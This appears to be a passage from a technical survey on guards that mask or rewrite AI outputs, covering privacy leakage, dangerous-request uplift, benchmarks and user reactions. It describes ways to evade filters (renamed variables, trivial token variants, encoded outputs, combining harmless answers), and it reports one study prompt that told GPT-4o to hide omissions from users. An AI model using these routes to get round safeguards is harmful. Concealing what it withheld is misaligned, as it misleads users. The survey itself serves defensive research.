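A filter that removes the exact words of a confidential or copyrighted text can still leave its content. In 2022, GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested this option with a famous square-root routine from the video game Quake. Copilot stopped when they gave it the start of the original, but when they translated the variable names into French, it completed the routine with French names.

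Ippolito and colleagues then built a stricter filter, MemFree, for GPT-Neo, a family of models with public training data. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence stored from the training data and, if so, makes the model choose another. This blocks every stored sequence, but the model often chose a trivial variant, such as "&" for "and", a misspelling or a change in capitalisation, and then continued the memorised passage. Such variants can also get past BloomScrub.

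Earlier studies mostly counted exact copies. Ippolito and colleagues also counted near copies from unfiltered models and found up to twice as much memorised text, though they warn that their similarity score may produce some false matches.

Researchers have since begun to measure near copies as well as exact ones. *Retracing the Past* (2025) found that both are common in leaked training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) counts long passages that nearly match a book, because a copy of many thousands of tokens is rarely perfect. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) estimates the risk of such copies.

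Looser matching may also produce more false positives. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a match alone doesn't prove memorisation, because a model can also produce very predictable text that it never saw. The paper sets its threshold by checking how easily the model produces comparable text from outside its training data. Similarly, an operator could run a near-copy filter on text known to be harmless to see how often it flags ordinary phrases.

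### Secrets that stand alone

Masking is still worthwhile for random passwords because, unlike a city, they normally can't be inferred from the rest of the sentence. If the shop's model writes "Your temporary password is" and then 16 random characters from the 94 on a keyboard, replacing them with 16 asterisks reveals the length but leaves an attacker about 105 bits to guess. Removing every copy of the password therefore removes nearly all the risk.

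Card numbers and access keys are hard to infer if the guard masks enough of their characters. Suppose it leaves the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit card number visible. The six hidden digits have a million possible values, and the checksum rules out nine tenths of them, leaving 100,000. That is too many to try by hand, but far fewer than for a fully masked number.

Redacted facts can still be inferred if they are predictable or available elsewhere. If a password combines a dog's name and a birth year, a reader could guess it from a conversation about the dog's birthday. A reader could also look up a masked phone number if its owner's name is still visible and a public directory lists both.

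*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) makes a broader case against relying on redaction. It accepts that sanitisation can remove specified information, but argues that nobody can specify in advance everything private in free text, because what counts as private depends on the context. This is a strong objection to calling a redacted conversation anonymous, but a much weaker one to a rule like "never output an access key", because the operator can specify exactly what to remove.

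The removal rate *r* in the earlier decision rule therefore depends on the kind of secret. For a random password, *r* is roughly the chance that the guard finds every copy. In the ferry example, the guard finds the only copy of the city's name, but removing it takes away just 2 of the 10 bits. If harm is proportional to the bits given away, which is a crude assumption, *r* is only 0.2. Even with a retention rate of 0.95, the two rates add up to 1.15, not much better than deleting words at random. The shop would do better to rewrite that sentence without the ferries and the tram, or to leave it out.

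## Whether an edited answer to a dangerous request is still dangerous

Hiding a phone number or a city protects the person an answer is about, but when a user asks for dangerous instructions, the guard has to protect people from what the user might do with the answer. An edited answer is still dangerous if it leaves the user much better able to cause harm than before they asked. How well editing can prevent that depends on which parts of the answer contain the dangerous information.

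| Where the hazard sits | Example | What the guard has to remove |
|---|---|---|
| In one span | An insult, or a password that still works | The span and every copy of it |
| Across a procedure | Instructions in which every step contributes | Something the reader needs and can't get elsewhere |
| Only in a combination | Which nights a warehouse is empty, which door doesn't lock, and when the cameras are off | Enough of the facts to break the combination |

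Redaction works well on insults and passwords. It is much harder in the warehouse example, because a cleaner, a locksmith or an electrician might need any one of the three facts, so a guard that judges one sentence at a time would pass them all. If the facts come up in separate conversations, a guard that sees only one conversation would find nothing to edit.

### Removing one step from a procedure

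Suppose a harmful procedure has five steps and the guard deletes step three. The reader can still carry it out if they can get that step from general knowledge, a search or another model. The table uses invented numbers to show the chance that a reader gets all five steps, assuming they find or miss each step independently. The last column shows the share of the full answer's help that the deletion removes.

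| Chance of finding each step alone | No answer | Answer without step three | Full answer | Help removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every step | 3% | 50% | 100% | 52% |
| 2% for step three, 90% for the others | 1.3% | 2% | 100% | 99% |
| 90% for step three, 50% for the others | 6% | 90% | 100% | 11% |

The guard deletes a fifth of the procedure in every row, but it removes anywhere from 11% to 99% of the help. To remove the most help, it has to identify the step that is hardest to find, which may not be the one that looks most alarming.

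A reader needs only one source to fill in a redacted step. If they have a 30% chance of already knowing the step, a 50% chance of finding it in a search and a 60% chance of getting it from another model, and these are independent, they have an 86% chance of filling it in. A placeholder such as [TEMPERATURE] makes the search easier by naming what is missing.

Developers face the same problem when they publish a biological AI tool but withhold some details of how they built it. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute describes its test of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from limited information. The institute expects agents to get better at this, which would make withholding details a weaker safeguard.

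Some evaluators already mark incomplete answers as unsafe. Under the grading rules in *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking questions, an answer passes if a malicious reader would still have to supply all the key steps, and fails if it gives a partial recipe that substantially narrows the search. An answer with four of the five steps would probably fail in every row of the table, even the second, where the deletion removes almost all the help. That is a sensible default for a grader who doesn't know what readers can find elsewhere, but it could reject some edits that work.

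### Measuring what the reader learns

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure harm by how much a response raises the reader's chance of knowing a forbidden answer. They call this *impermissible information leakage*. If the reader gives the forbidden answer a probability of *p*₀ before the response and *p*₁ after it, the leakage is

*L* = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀).

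The logarithm alone depends only on the ratio, so it would treat a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same as one from 0.001 to 0.009. Both are ninefold, but after the first rise the reader almost certainly knows the answer, and after the second they almost certainly don't. Multiplying by *p*₁ corrects for this. With natural logarithms, the results are:

| Before | After | log(*p*₁ / *p*₀) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
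| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The first rise represents 100 times as much leakage as the second. A response leaks no information if it tells the reader nothing new, even when its subject is alarming.

The formula can also score an edit by the share of leakage it removes. Two edits that delete the same number of words can score very differently. Suppose the draft would raise the reader's chance from 0.1 to 0.9. If the edited version raises it only to 0.3, the leakage falls from 1.98 to 0.33, so the edit removes 83% of it. If the edited version still raises the chance to 0.6, the leakage is 1.08 and the edit removes only 46%.

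Leakage doesn't measure how bad the harm would be. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 means eight more readers per thousand know the answer, which hardly matters for a card trick but could matter a lot for a weapon. Leakage also doesn't measure whether readers who know the answer could act on it.

In an experiment, an AI model was more likely to correctly answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry after receiving responses that had mostly passed a safety filter.

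### A limit on leakage and its cost

Glukhov and colleagues then propose a limit, *ε*, on the average leakage from one interaction. The limit must hold for the most revealing prompt and for the reader who would learn the most from the response. Over *k* interactions, the total leakage is at most *kε* plus a term for how much the responses depend on each other. That term is zero if the responses are independent once the true answer is fixed, or if the true answer fully determines them.

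One way to satisfy the limit is to withhold responses at random. The guard delivers the model's response with probability *t* and otherwise delivers an empty one, where

*t* = *ε* / (largest possible leakage),

or 1 if the limit is higher than the largest possible leakage. If one response could leak as much as 2 and the limit is 0.1, *t* is 0.05, so the user gets a response one time in 20. To keep the total over ten interactions below 0.1, the guard would have to set *ε* to 0.01 and respond one time in 200.

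Honest users suffer the same loss. If an empty response is worth nothing to them, the guard cuts the expected value of each interaction to exactly *t* times what it was, a 95% reduction in the example.

The limit also applies only to the average. One malicious reader in 20 still gets the whole response, and a reader who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it at least once. This is poor protection against a severe hazard. Random withholding is more useful for proving that a guard can satisfy the limit than as a design for a guard.

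A second theorem covers every guard that satisfies the limit, including any editing guard that does. It treats an honest user as someone who also wants to learn the answer to a question, and it caps what they can learn from a response at the sum of three amounts:

- the limit *ε*
- whatever the honest question asks that the forbidden answer wouldn't settle
- whatever the response teaches a malicious reader about permitted answers.

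If a safety engineer and a saboteur want exactly the same fact, removing it to stop the saboteur can leave the engineer with almost nothing. If the engineer only needs to know the warning signs of sabotage, a guard can give a useful answer without helping the saboteur much. Editing therefore works best when honest and malicious users need different things.

These proofs assume that the operator can specify the forbidden questions and what malicious readers might already believe. The operator must also find the largest leakage over every possible prompt, which nobody can do for a real chatbot. The theorems show that a strict limit makes answers less useful to honest users, but they don't show how much less useful for any deployed system.

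### Why a guard can't judge every meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no guard that judges texts by their meaning can be complete. If so, an operator can't rely on such a guard to avoid this trade-off. The argument covers editing guards because the paper's definition of censorship includes replacing a forbidden text with a permitted one.

Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, which sets the limit mentioned earlier on judging what a program will do. They acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. The theorem also doesn't rule out a guard that blocks any program it can't prove harmless, though such a guard would block many useful programs too.

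Their next argument does apply to texts of limited length. Encoding a forbidden text doesn't make it permissible if the reader can decode it. Without information about which codes the reader can decode, a guard can't rule out that an innocent sentence stands for a forbidden one. If the model can apply any code a user describes, the guard has to permit everything or nothing.

The proof allows a code that pairs any harmless sentence with any forbidden text. "Your parcel is late" could stand for a complete set of dangerous instructions, but only if the reader's codebook already contained them, in which case the sentence would leak nothing by the 2024 measure. The realistic threat is a general code that works on text the reader has never seen. Models sometimes make mistakes when applying such codes, although software tools can help.

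The argument also depends on the guard seeing only the output. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't hold for a guard that also reads the prompt, where a request to use a code would normally appear. Most of the guards described so far read the prompt.

A rewriting guard might also destroy a hidden message by changing the words that carry it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail for guards that edit prompts. The proof uses watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a text's choice of words. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, a harmful instruction can survive the same edits and reach a model built to read it.

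Ball and colleagues also prove that, for any model, there could be another whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, locked messages that take a long, fixed amount of computing to open. An ordinary reader couldn't open the puzzle either, so the result has little bearing on a recipe that someone wants to read and follow. It applies better to a plan whose harm appears only when someone carries it out, such as their example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

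A user can combine individually harmless responses into something dangerous, even if the guard judges each one perfectly. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a guard that sees one response at a time can't account for what the user will combine it with. But the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. For example, a model that prints the alphabet supplies every letter of a forbidden text, but only someone who already had the text could put them in the right order. Combined answers are most dangerous when the pieces are hard to find but easy to put together.

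For these reasons, Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as a computer security problem, by controlling who can use a system and monitoring what they do. An operator that monitors whole accounts might notice the three questions about the warehouse, which a guard that edits single answers would almost certainly miss.

### Why a partial answer may be safe enough

These arguments all concern readers who are trying to get around the guard, and most users aren't. Removing a dangerous step protects well against accidents because the reader has no reason to look for it. If the guard removes the bad advice given to the customer with the cracked heater cable and tells them to unplug the heater, the danger is probably over.

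If one person in 10,000 who asks a question intends harm, refusing everyone also withholds help from the 9,999 others, and the one may find the answer in a library. The important measure is *marginal uplift*, the extra help compared with what the person could already get. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this idea in a small trial that compared the help novices got from a new model, Beam, with the help they got from Kimi K3. The trial found no material uplift from either model, but the sample was too small to show a significant difference.

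Removing quantities can make a procedure much harder to follow. If a guard hides three quantities and each has ten plausible values, there are 1,000 combinations, and trying one a day could take almost three years. But if the reader can test each quantity separately, 30 trials are enough, and if they can narrow each one to two values, only eight combinations remain. Hiding the order of five steps leaves 120 possible orders, but the reader may be able to rule out many of them because some steps must come before others.

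OpenAI relied on similar reasoning when it trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers. According to Yuan and colleagues, the company changed its policy on wrongdoing to depend on whether a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Under that policy, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods of car theft but no targeted instructions. If the user says they intend harm, it should refuse even the overview.

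The best evidence comes from two OpenAI test models, smaller than GPT-5, that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers who hadn't seen the policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. By this measure, partial answers were at least as safe as the alternative, but the reviewers judged risk by reading the answers, without seeing what anyone could do with them.

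### Evidence on partial answers

A more recent comparison is less favourable to high-level answers. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, sorted the answers by type, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether each one was safe. Refusals were too rare to include.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
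|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.6% | 52.1% |

Uppaal and colleagues found that high-level answers were no safer than direct ones. For example, an answer about refund fraud could contain no instructions and still reveal that a shop never opens returned boxes. It would be safer to explain how a shop can check its returns. They also found that models were less consistently safe when users asked for explanations or troubleshooting than when they asked for plans and procedures. Deleting numbered steps wouldn't make an explanation safe if it still included the weak point.

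The table doesn't prove that making an answer more general has no effect. The type of answer was left to the models, which may have given high-level answers mainly to the riskiest requests. The judge was also imprecise. In a check on one model's answers to these ambiguous requests, its harm scores differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Still, a gap of almost 40 points is a good reason for a rewriting guard to change the task instead of answering the same question vaguely.

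*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) is the closest test of edited answers. Several guards assigned draft answers about biology one of four actions: allow, warn, redact or refuse. The warn action removed numbered steps and exact numbers. The redact action also removed bulleted instructions and replaced phrases that gave practical guidance.

Mahato measured the share of 120 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that the delivered responses still answered correctly. None of the guard settings selected for the final comparison lowered that share by more than five percentage points, or six questions. This is weak evidence about procedures, because deleting numbered steps from a response can easily leave its multiple-choice answer intact.

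Some of the guards reacted more to a draft's form than to its danger. One looked only at features of the draft, such as numbered steps and exact numbers. Ordinary laboratory instructions also have numbered steps, and with this guard the system intervened on 97.7% of legitimate biology questions, including some that the main models had themselves refused.

Mahato also tried to verify automatically that edits had removed dangerous content. Three AI judges had to identify the direction in which a controlled edit had changed a text. They were right 36% to 59% of the time, far below the required 90%. Asking about one criterion at a time helped, but Mahato concluded that the study did not support any claim of verified content removal or reduced biological risk.

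No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much people can achieve with edited answers compared with full ones. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists human experiments on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In one, 15 groups planned an attack with either the web alone or the web and a language model. This comparison measures how much access to a model helps, but not how much editing its answers would reduce that help.

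The largest public laboratory trial has the same limitation. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus. Half could use language models without safety classifiers, and the other half had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. But the group with models did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

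If full answers barely help people finish, edited ones probably don't help much either, but the trial's result may already be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on a reader's lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills.

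Full access helped much more with written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models had their usual safeguards, yet 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

An experiment could directly measure the effect of editing by giving three groups a search engine, then also giving the second group edited answers and the third group full answers. If 10% of the first group succeeded, 20% of the second and 50% of the third, editing would have removed 75% of the help. With success rates as low as in the laboratory trial, researchers would need about 900 people in each group to reliably detect a fall from 5% to 2.5%. They could use far fewer people for written tasks, where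 full answers make a much larger difference.

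## What editing costs in coherence and usefulness

Most edits remove some legitimate content along with the hazard, and some leave text that reads badly or that software can't process. In the decision rule, the retention rate *k* is the share of legitimate content that survives. The earlier examples mostly used invented values for *k* and the removal rate *r*, but the RedacBench benchmark measures both on the same texts.

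### Counting the facts that survive

To build RedacBench, Jeon and colleagues collected 514 texts and wrote 187 confidentiality policies. One policy protects only the names of instructors, while another covers a company's strategic plans. For each text, a language model listed the facts a reader could infer, including unstated ones, and two experts corrected the lists. The final lists contain 8,053 facts, about 16 per text, each marked with any policies that revealing it would violate.

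In the test, a model redacts each text to comply with the policies. GPT-4.1 mini then judges whether a reader could still infer each fact. The share of sensitive facts removed is an estimate of *r*, and the share of other facts that remain is an estimate of *k*.

The simplest method is masking, in which the model removes sensitive words and phrases. A second method, rewriting, adapts adversarial anonymisation. The model lists everything that violates the policy, then replaces those details with general descriptions, so "John Doe" might become "the employee". In a third method, the model rewrites its own output a second time.

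| Editor | Method | Sensitive facts removed | Other facts kept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Masking | 38.9% | 80.2% | 119.1 |
| GPT-5 | One rewrite | 72.3% | 48.7% | 121.0 |
| GPT-5 | Two rewrites | 77.1% | 45.6% | 122.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | Masking | 41.8% | 75.8% | 117.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | Two rewrites | 80.9% | 37.6% | 118.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One rewrite | 59.5% | 68.6% | 128.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Two rewrites | 61.7% | 54.6% | 116.3 |
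| The researchers | By hand | 62.8% | 85.2% | 148.0 |

If we add the percentage of sensitive facts removed to the percentage of other facts kept, random deletion would give a sum of about 100 and a perfect edit 200. All 33 combinations of model and method that Jeon and colleagues tested fall between 116 and 128, so most of them just trade one percentage for the other. With GPT-5 mini, going from masking to two rewrites almost doubles the share of sensitive facts removed and halves the share of other facts kept, while the sum rises by less than one point. A larger model doesn't necessarily raise the sum. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of its family, had a slightly higher sum than GPT-5 with every method, because it removed fewer sensitive facts but kept more of the others.

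The hand-editing result suggests that models could do much better on the same texts. But the researchers had compiled the lists of facts themselves, which may have helped them.

In an email from the energy company Enron, the writer recommends Patti Sullivan for an award, citing about two months of seven-day weeks and frequent starts before 4 a.m. GPT-4.1 mini's masked version keeps the seven-day weeks. The model's first rewrite replaces the working hours with "exceptional dedication", so the email still recommends her but omits the best reasons for the award. The second rewrite changes only the greeting, from "Bob" to "The manager", and the signature, from "Phillip" to "The supervisor".

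The texts are 342 Enron emails, 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State and 36 student essays, not model responses. Jeon and colleagues chose them because they contained sensitive material. An online shop's reply with one phone number should be much easier to edit. The emails are also public, so the judge may have memorized a fact that the editor removed and count it as still inferable.

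A streaming guard has to edit before it has received the whole text. When GPT-4.1 nano received the texts in pieces rather than whole, the share of sensitive facts it removed fell from 64.1% to 55.2%, and the share of other facts it kept rose from 52.6% to 60.9%. It edited less because it didn't yet have the later text that made some earlier details sensitive.

### What the scores mean for the choice to edit

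To use these scores as *r* and *k*, the shop has to assume that harm is proportional to the number of sensitive facts that survive, and value to the number of other facts that survive. The table keeps the rule's other values the same as before (*V* = 1, *H* = 20 and *c* = 0.02).

| Method | *r* | *k* | Editing beats passing and blocking | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, masking | 0.389 | 0.802 | From 2.8% to 6.4% | 0.17 |
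| GPT-5 mini, two rewrites | 0.809 | 0.376 | From 4.0% to 9.3% | 0.17 |
| Invented guard from the earlier example | 0.800 | 0.700 | From 2% to 17% | 0.48 |

The two real methods, masking and rewriting, suit drafts with different levels of risk. An operator with both would pass drafts with less than a 2.8% chance of being hazardous, mask those up to about 5.1%, rewrite those up to 9.3%, and block the rest. But either method gains at most about a sixth of the value of a complete answer. The figure for rewriting is lower still, because two rewrites take four model calls and cost more than the table allows for.

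The assumption about proportions is crude. One access key can do more harm than ten other sensitive facts, and a customer may care only about the delivery date. Jeon and colleagues tried weighting the policies by severity, from 1 to 5, which lowered the removal rates by at most one percentage point, but this is a weak test because 85% of the policies had a severity of 4 or 5. The facts also overlap, so a single edit can count twice. For example, one published list contains two entries about the same plan to reduce the equity a property deal needs.

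The rates also can't capture improvements, such as those Aligner made to overcautious drafts, because *k* measures only how much of the original answer remains.

### Stricter judges give different rates

GPT-4.1 mini looks like a reliable judge of clear cases. It missed only 1.45% of the facts in the unedited texts, and it wrongly counted 2.62% of facts as inferable after the evidence for them had been removed. But edited texts contain many unclear cases, which neither test covered. For example, the original Enron email gives a named colleague's personal leave as the reason Sullivan had to step in, and the rewrite mentions only "a colleague's absence". Judges can reasonably disagree about whether the original fact survives.

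They do disagree, and by a lot. Jeon and colleagues had five models judge the same texts, which GPT-4.1 had masked.

| Judge | Sensitive facts removed | Other facts kept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 31.8% | 86.4% | 118.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.4% | 82.0% | 118.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.9% | 48.6% | 122.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.2% | 41.5% | 119.7 |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 36.8% | 123.4 |

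A stricter judge requires more evidence that a reader could infer a fact, so it finds fewer surviving facts of both kinds. The sum stays much the same, which makes it the most trustworthy number in the benchmark. The separate rates, which determine the thresholds, are much less certain. The shop should switch from masking to blocking at a probability of about 6% with GPT-4.1 mini's rates, but at about 13% with GPT-5's. Before using such rates, an operator should have people check a sample of edited responses.

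### Measuring how well the result reads

A text can read well after losing much of its content. A judge model scored GPT-4.1's masked texts 89.1 out of 100 for readability and its single rewrites 94.8. But the rewrites had lost 45% of the legitimate facts and the masked texts only 18%, so choosing edits by readability would favor the ones that lost more facts. In a separate check, 150 of the 4,460 facts in GPT-4.1's rewritten texts (3.4%) had no support in the originals.

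Researchers who work on *text detoxification*, which means rewriting rude text politely without changing its meaning, measure fluency separately from content. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, report on a contest in 15 languages that gave every rewrite three scores between 0 and 1:

- *Style* is a classifier's estimate of how likely the text is to be non-toxic. A rewrite gets 0 if it is more toxic than the original and 1 if it is less toxic than a human's rewrite.
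- *Similarity* compares numerical representations of the texts' meanings. According to *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), a paper by one of the teams, likeness to the original counts for 40% and likeness to the human rewrite for 60%.
- *Fluency* comes from a model designed to assess translations, which compares the rewrite with the original and the human version.

The final score is the product of the three, so text that is fluent but insulting scores badly, as does text that is polite but meaningless. The table shows the average scores for English.

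| Version | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 0.533 | 0.892 | 0.739 | 0.353 |
| Software deletes words on a list | 0.826 | 0.882 | 0.663 | 0.473 |
| Rewrite by MetaDetox, the best team in English | 0.933 | 0.861 | 0.915 | 0.742 |
| Rewrite by a human | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.885 | 0.822 |

Deleting words made the rude sentences less fluent, while MetaDetox's rewrites were more fluent than the originals. Deletion reduced fluency in all nine languages for which the contest supplied training data, by amounts ranging from 0.01 in German to 0.11 in Chinese. Averaged over those languages, the combined score was 0.536 for deletion, 0.685 for the best team and 0.854 for humans.

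Deleting swear words barely affected similarity, because they carry little of a sentence's meaning. A guard that deletes a dose or a date removes much more meaning, but the similarity score might still barely change, since two sentences that differ only in the day of a delivery are otherwise almost identical.

Automatic fluency scores need some caution. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) found that perplexity, a common measure of how unlikely a language model rates a text, matched human ratings poorly when calculated with GPT-2. Dementieva and colleagues tested general language models as judges of fluency, and none reached a correlation of 0.35 with human ratings in any language. The task may have been hard partly because bad examples were rare, as people had judged 92% of 12,279 earlier rewrites to be as fluent as the originals. The GemDetox paper, however, reports that the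 contest's own measure agreed almost perfectly with human judgements.

An operator can also ask people to judge the edited text. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), native speakers of nine languages rated thousands of rewrites as fluent, partly fluent or not fluent, and separately marked whether each one kept the original meaning.

### Broken references, records and code

The detoxification scores apply to short comments, so they are of little use for judging damage that spreads through a longer answer. In these invented examples, the shop's guard has removed a name, a number or a whole sentence and left the rest unchanged.

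| What breaks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A reference | Ben Cole has your parcel. He is home after six. | He is home after six. |
| A subject | Ana Ruiz will collect the heater on Friday. | will collect the heater on Friday. |
| A data record | `{"order": 4471, "phone": 5550142}` | `{"order": 4471, "phone": [PHONE]}` |
| A program | `jordan = load_orders()` | `[NAME] = load_orders()` |

In the first example, the guard deleted the whole sentence that contained the name, so "he" no longer refers to anyone and the customer doesn't learn that somebody has the parcel. A better edit would be "A neighbour has your parcel", although that still reveals some information. In the second example, the customer can't tell whether to expect a courier or take the heater back to the shop. A placeholder would at least show that a person is coming.

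The data record is in JSON, a common format for passing information between programs. JSON doesn't allow an unquoted word like PHONE as a value, so the receiving program will reject the whole record, including the order number. Quoting the placeholder makes the record readable again, but a program that expects a number may still fail. The guard should instead read the record, replace only the phone field's value with something the program accepts, such as an empty value, and write the record out again.

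The last example is harder to catch. A detector has mistaken the variable `jordan` for a person's name, and the square brackets in the edited line make Python unpack a list that must contain exactly one item. If the shop has three orders, the program stops with an error. If it has one, the program carries on with a single order where it should have a list. The edited line is still valid Python, so it would pass a syntax check, and the operator would have to run the code to find the fault. It would be safer to mask only comments and text in quotation marks, where personal data and passwords in code usually appear.

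### How people rate partial answers

Users may prefer an incomplete answer to none. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate chatbot replies to everyday questions, such as how vaccines work. For each question, participants imagined having either a harmless or a malicious motive. For example, they might imagine asking about vaccines as a medical student or to prepare a speech full of false claims.

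GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question in advance. Each participant rated eight replies, four full answers and one of each of the other four types. This gave 3,840 sets of ratings on seven-point scales. The first row below gives the average rating for full answers, and the other rows give the difference from it.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Would use again | Frustration |
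|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Partial answer | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | −1.21 | +1.11 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Plain refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | −2.98 | +2.85 |

A partial answer did about 60% less harm than a plain refusal on each of these measures. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises an earlier study with a consistent result, in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. An operator should include a penalty for blocking in the decision rule, because people who received a plain refusal were much less willing to use the chatbot again.

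The transparency ratings are less encouraging. For the partial answers, GPT-4o was instructed to seem cooperative, stay vague and never mention that anything was missing. Participants still rated these answers slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason, probably because they didn't notice that anything had been withheld.

The ratings also don't measure safety. Participants' imagined motives made almost no difference to their ratings, and those playing a malicious user liked full answers too. A guard tuned to please its users would therefore tend to let more through. Training on automatic ratings could instead teach a rewriting guard to refuse. Zheng and colleagues also tested six models of the kind used to score answers during training, and these often ranked partial answers below every type of refusal.

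The experiment probably makes editing look better than it is. GPT-4o wrote the partial answers from scratch, so they had no gaps or broken references, and participants didn't have to use the answers. People who needed the missing details might have been much more annoyed. JudiAct's modest results on benchmarks that reward useful answers show that actual edits can fall well short of a well-written partial answer.

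### Whether to tell the user about an edit

An unmarked edit can mislead the reader. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant how to descale a kettle, and the draft answer gives a quantity of acid. If the guard removes the quantity without marking the omission, the customer may assume that the amount doesn't matter. A note that the answer is incomplete would prompt them to read the label.

But a notice can also make people suspicious of the rest of the text. *Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2021) tested this with official documents about TWA Flight 800, which exploded near New York in 1996. Investigators blamed a fuel tank, but some people believe a US Navy missile hit the plane. One group read documents that supported the official account. Another read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so no words were hidden. A control group read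 recipes.

| What people read | Average belief in a conspiracy (1 to 6) | Share leaning towards a conspiracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 | 26% |
| Documents without boxes | 2.32 | 18% |
| Documents with boxes | 2.52 | 24% |

The black redaction boxes cancelled about 70% of the documents' effect on average belief in a conspiracy. In a second experiment, the researchers told readers that the redactions protected aviation safety and national security, but belief was still higher with the boxes than without them. A masked phone number in a delivery message is unlikely to provoke the same reaction as government redactions, but the result suggests that explaining an edit may not remove all suspicion.

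*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people didn't consider a system's answers more accurate when it sometimes refused to answer than when it never refused. Telling users about one edit may therefore not make the system's other answers more convincing.

A notice can also reveal the hidden fact. Suppose someone asks the shop whether Ana Ruiz has ever ordered from it, and there is a 10% chance that she has. If the guard adds "We removed personal information from this answer" in 90% of cases where she has ordered and in 5% of cases where she hasn't, seeing the notice raises the probability that she has ordered to two thirds (0.09 ÷ 0.135). The shop can prevent this by giving the same reply whether or not she has ordered, such as "We can't discuss other customers' orders."

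The shop could also explain its editing before anyone asks a question. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who had used language models for mental health support and of professionals in the field, recommends, among other things, telling users about a system's limits before it refuses anything. A line at the start of every chat such as "We hide other people's personal details" reveals nothing about a particular answer. But the customer with the kettle couldn't tell from it that this answer is incomplete.

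The right notice therefore depends on what the reader might do with the answer. If acting on an incomplete answer could hurt someone, the guard should include a notice in that answer that something is missing and where to get help. In an answer about a customer's own order, a visible placeholder is usually fine, because staff can supply the detail. When even the type of information is sensitive, the general line at the start is safer. For dangerous instructions, the notice should mark the answer as incomplete without identifying the missing step.
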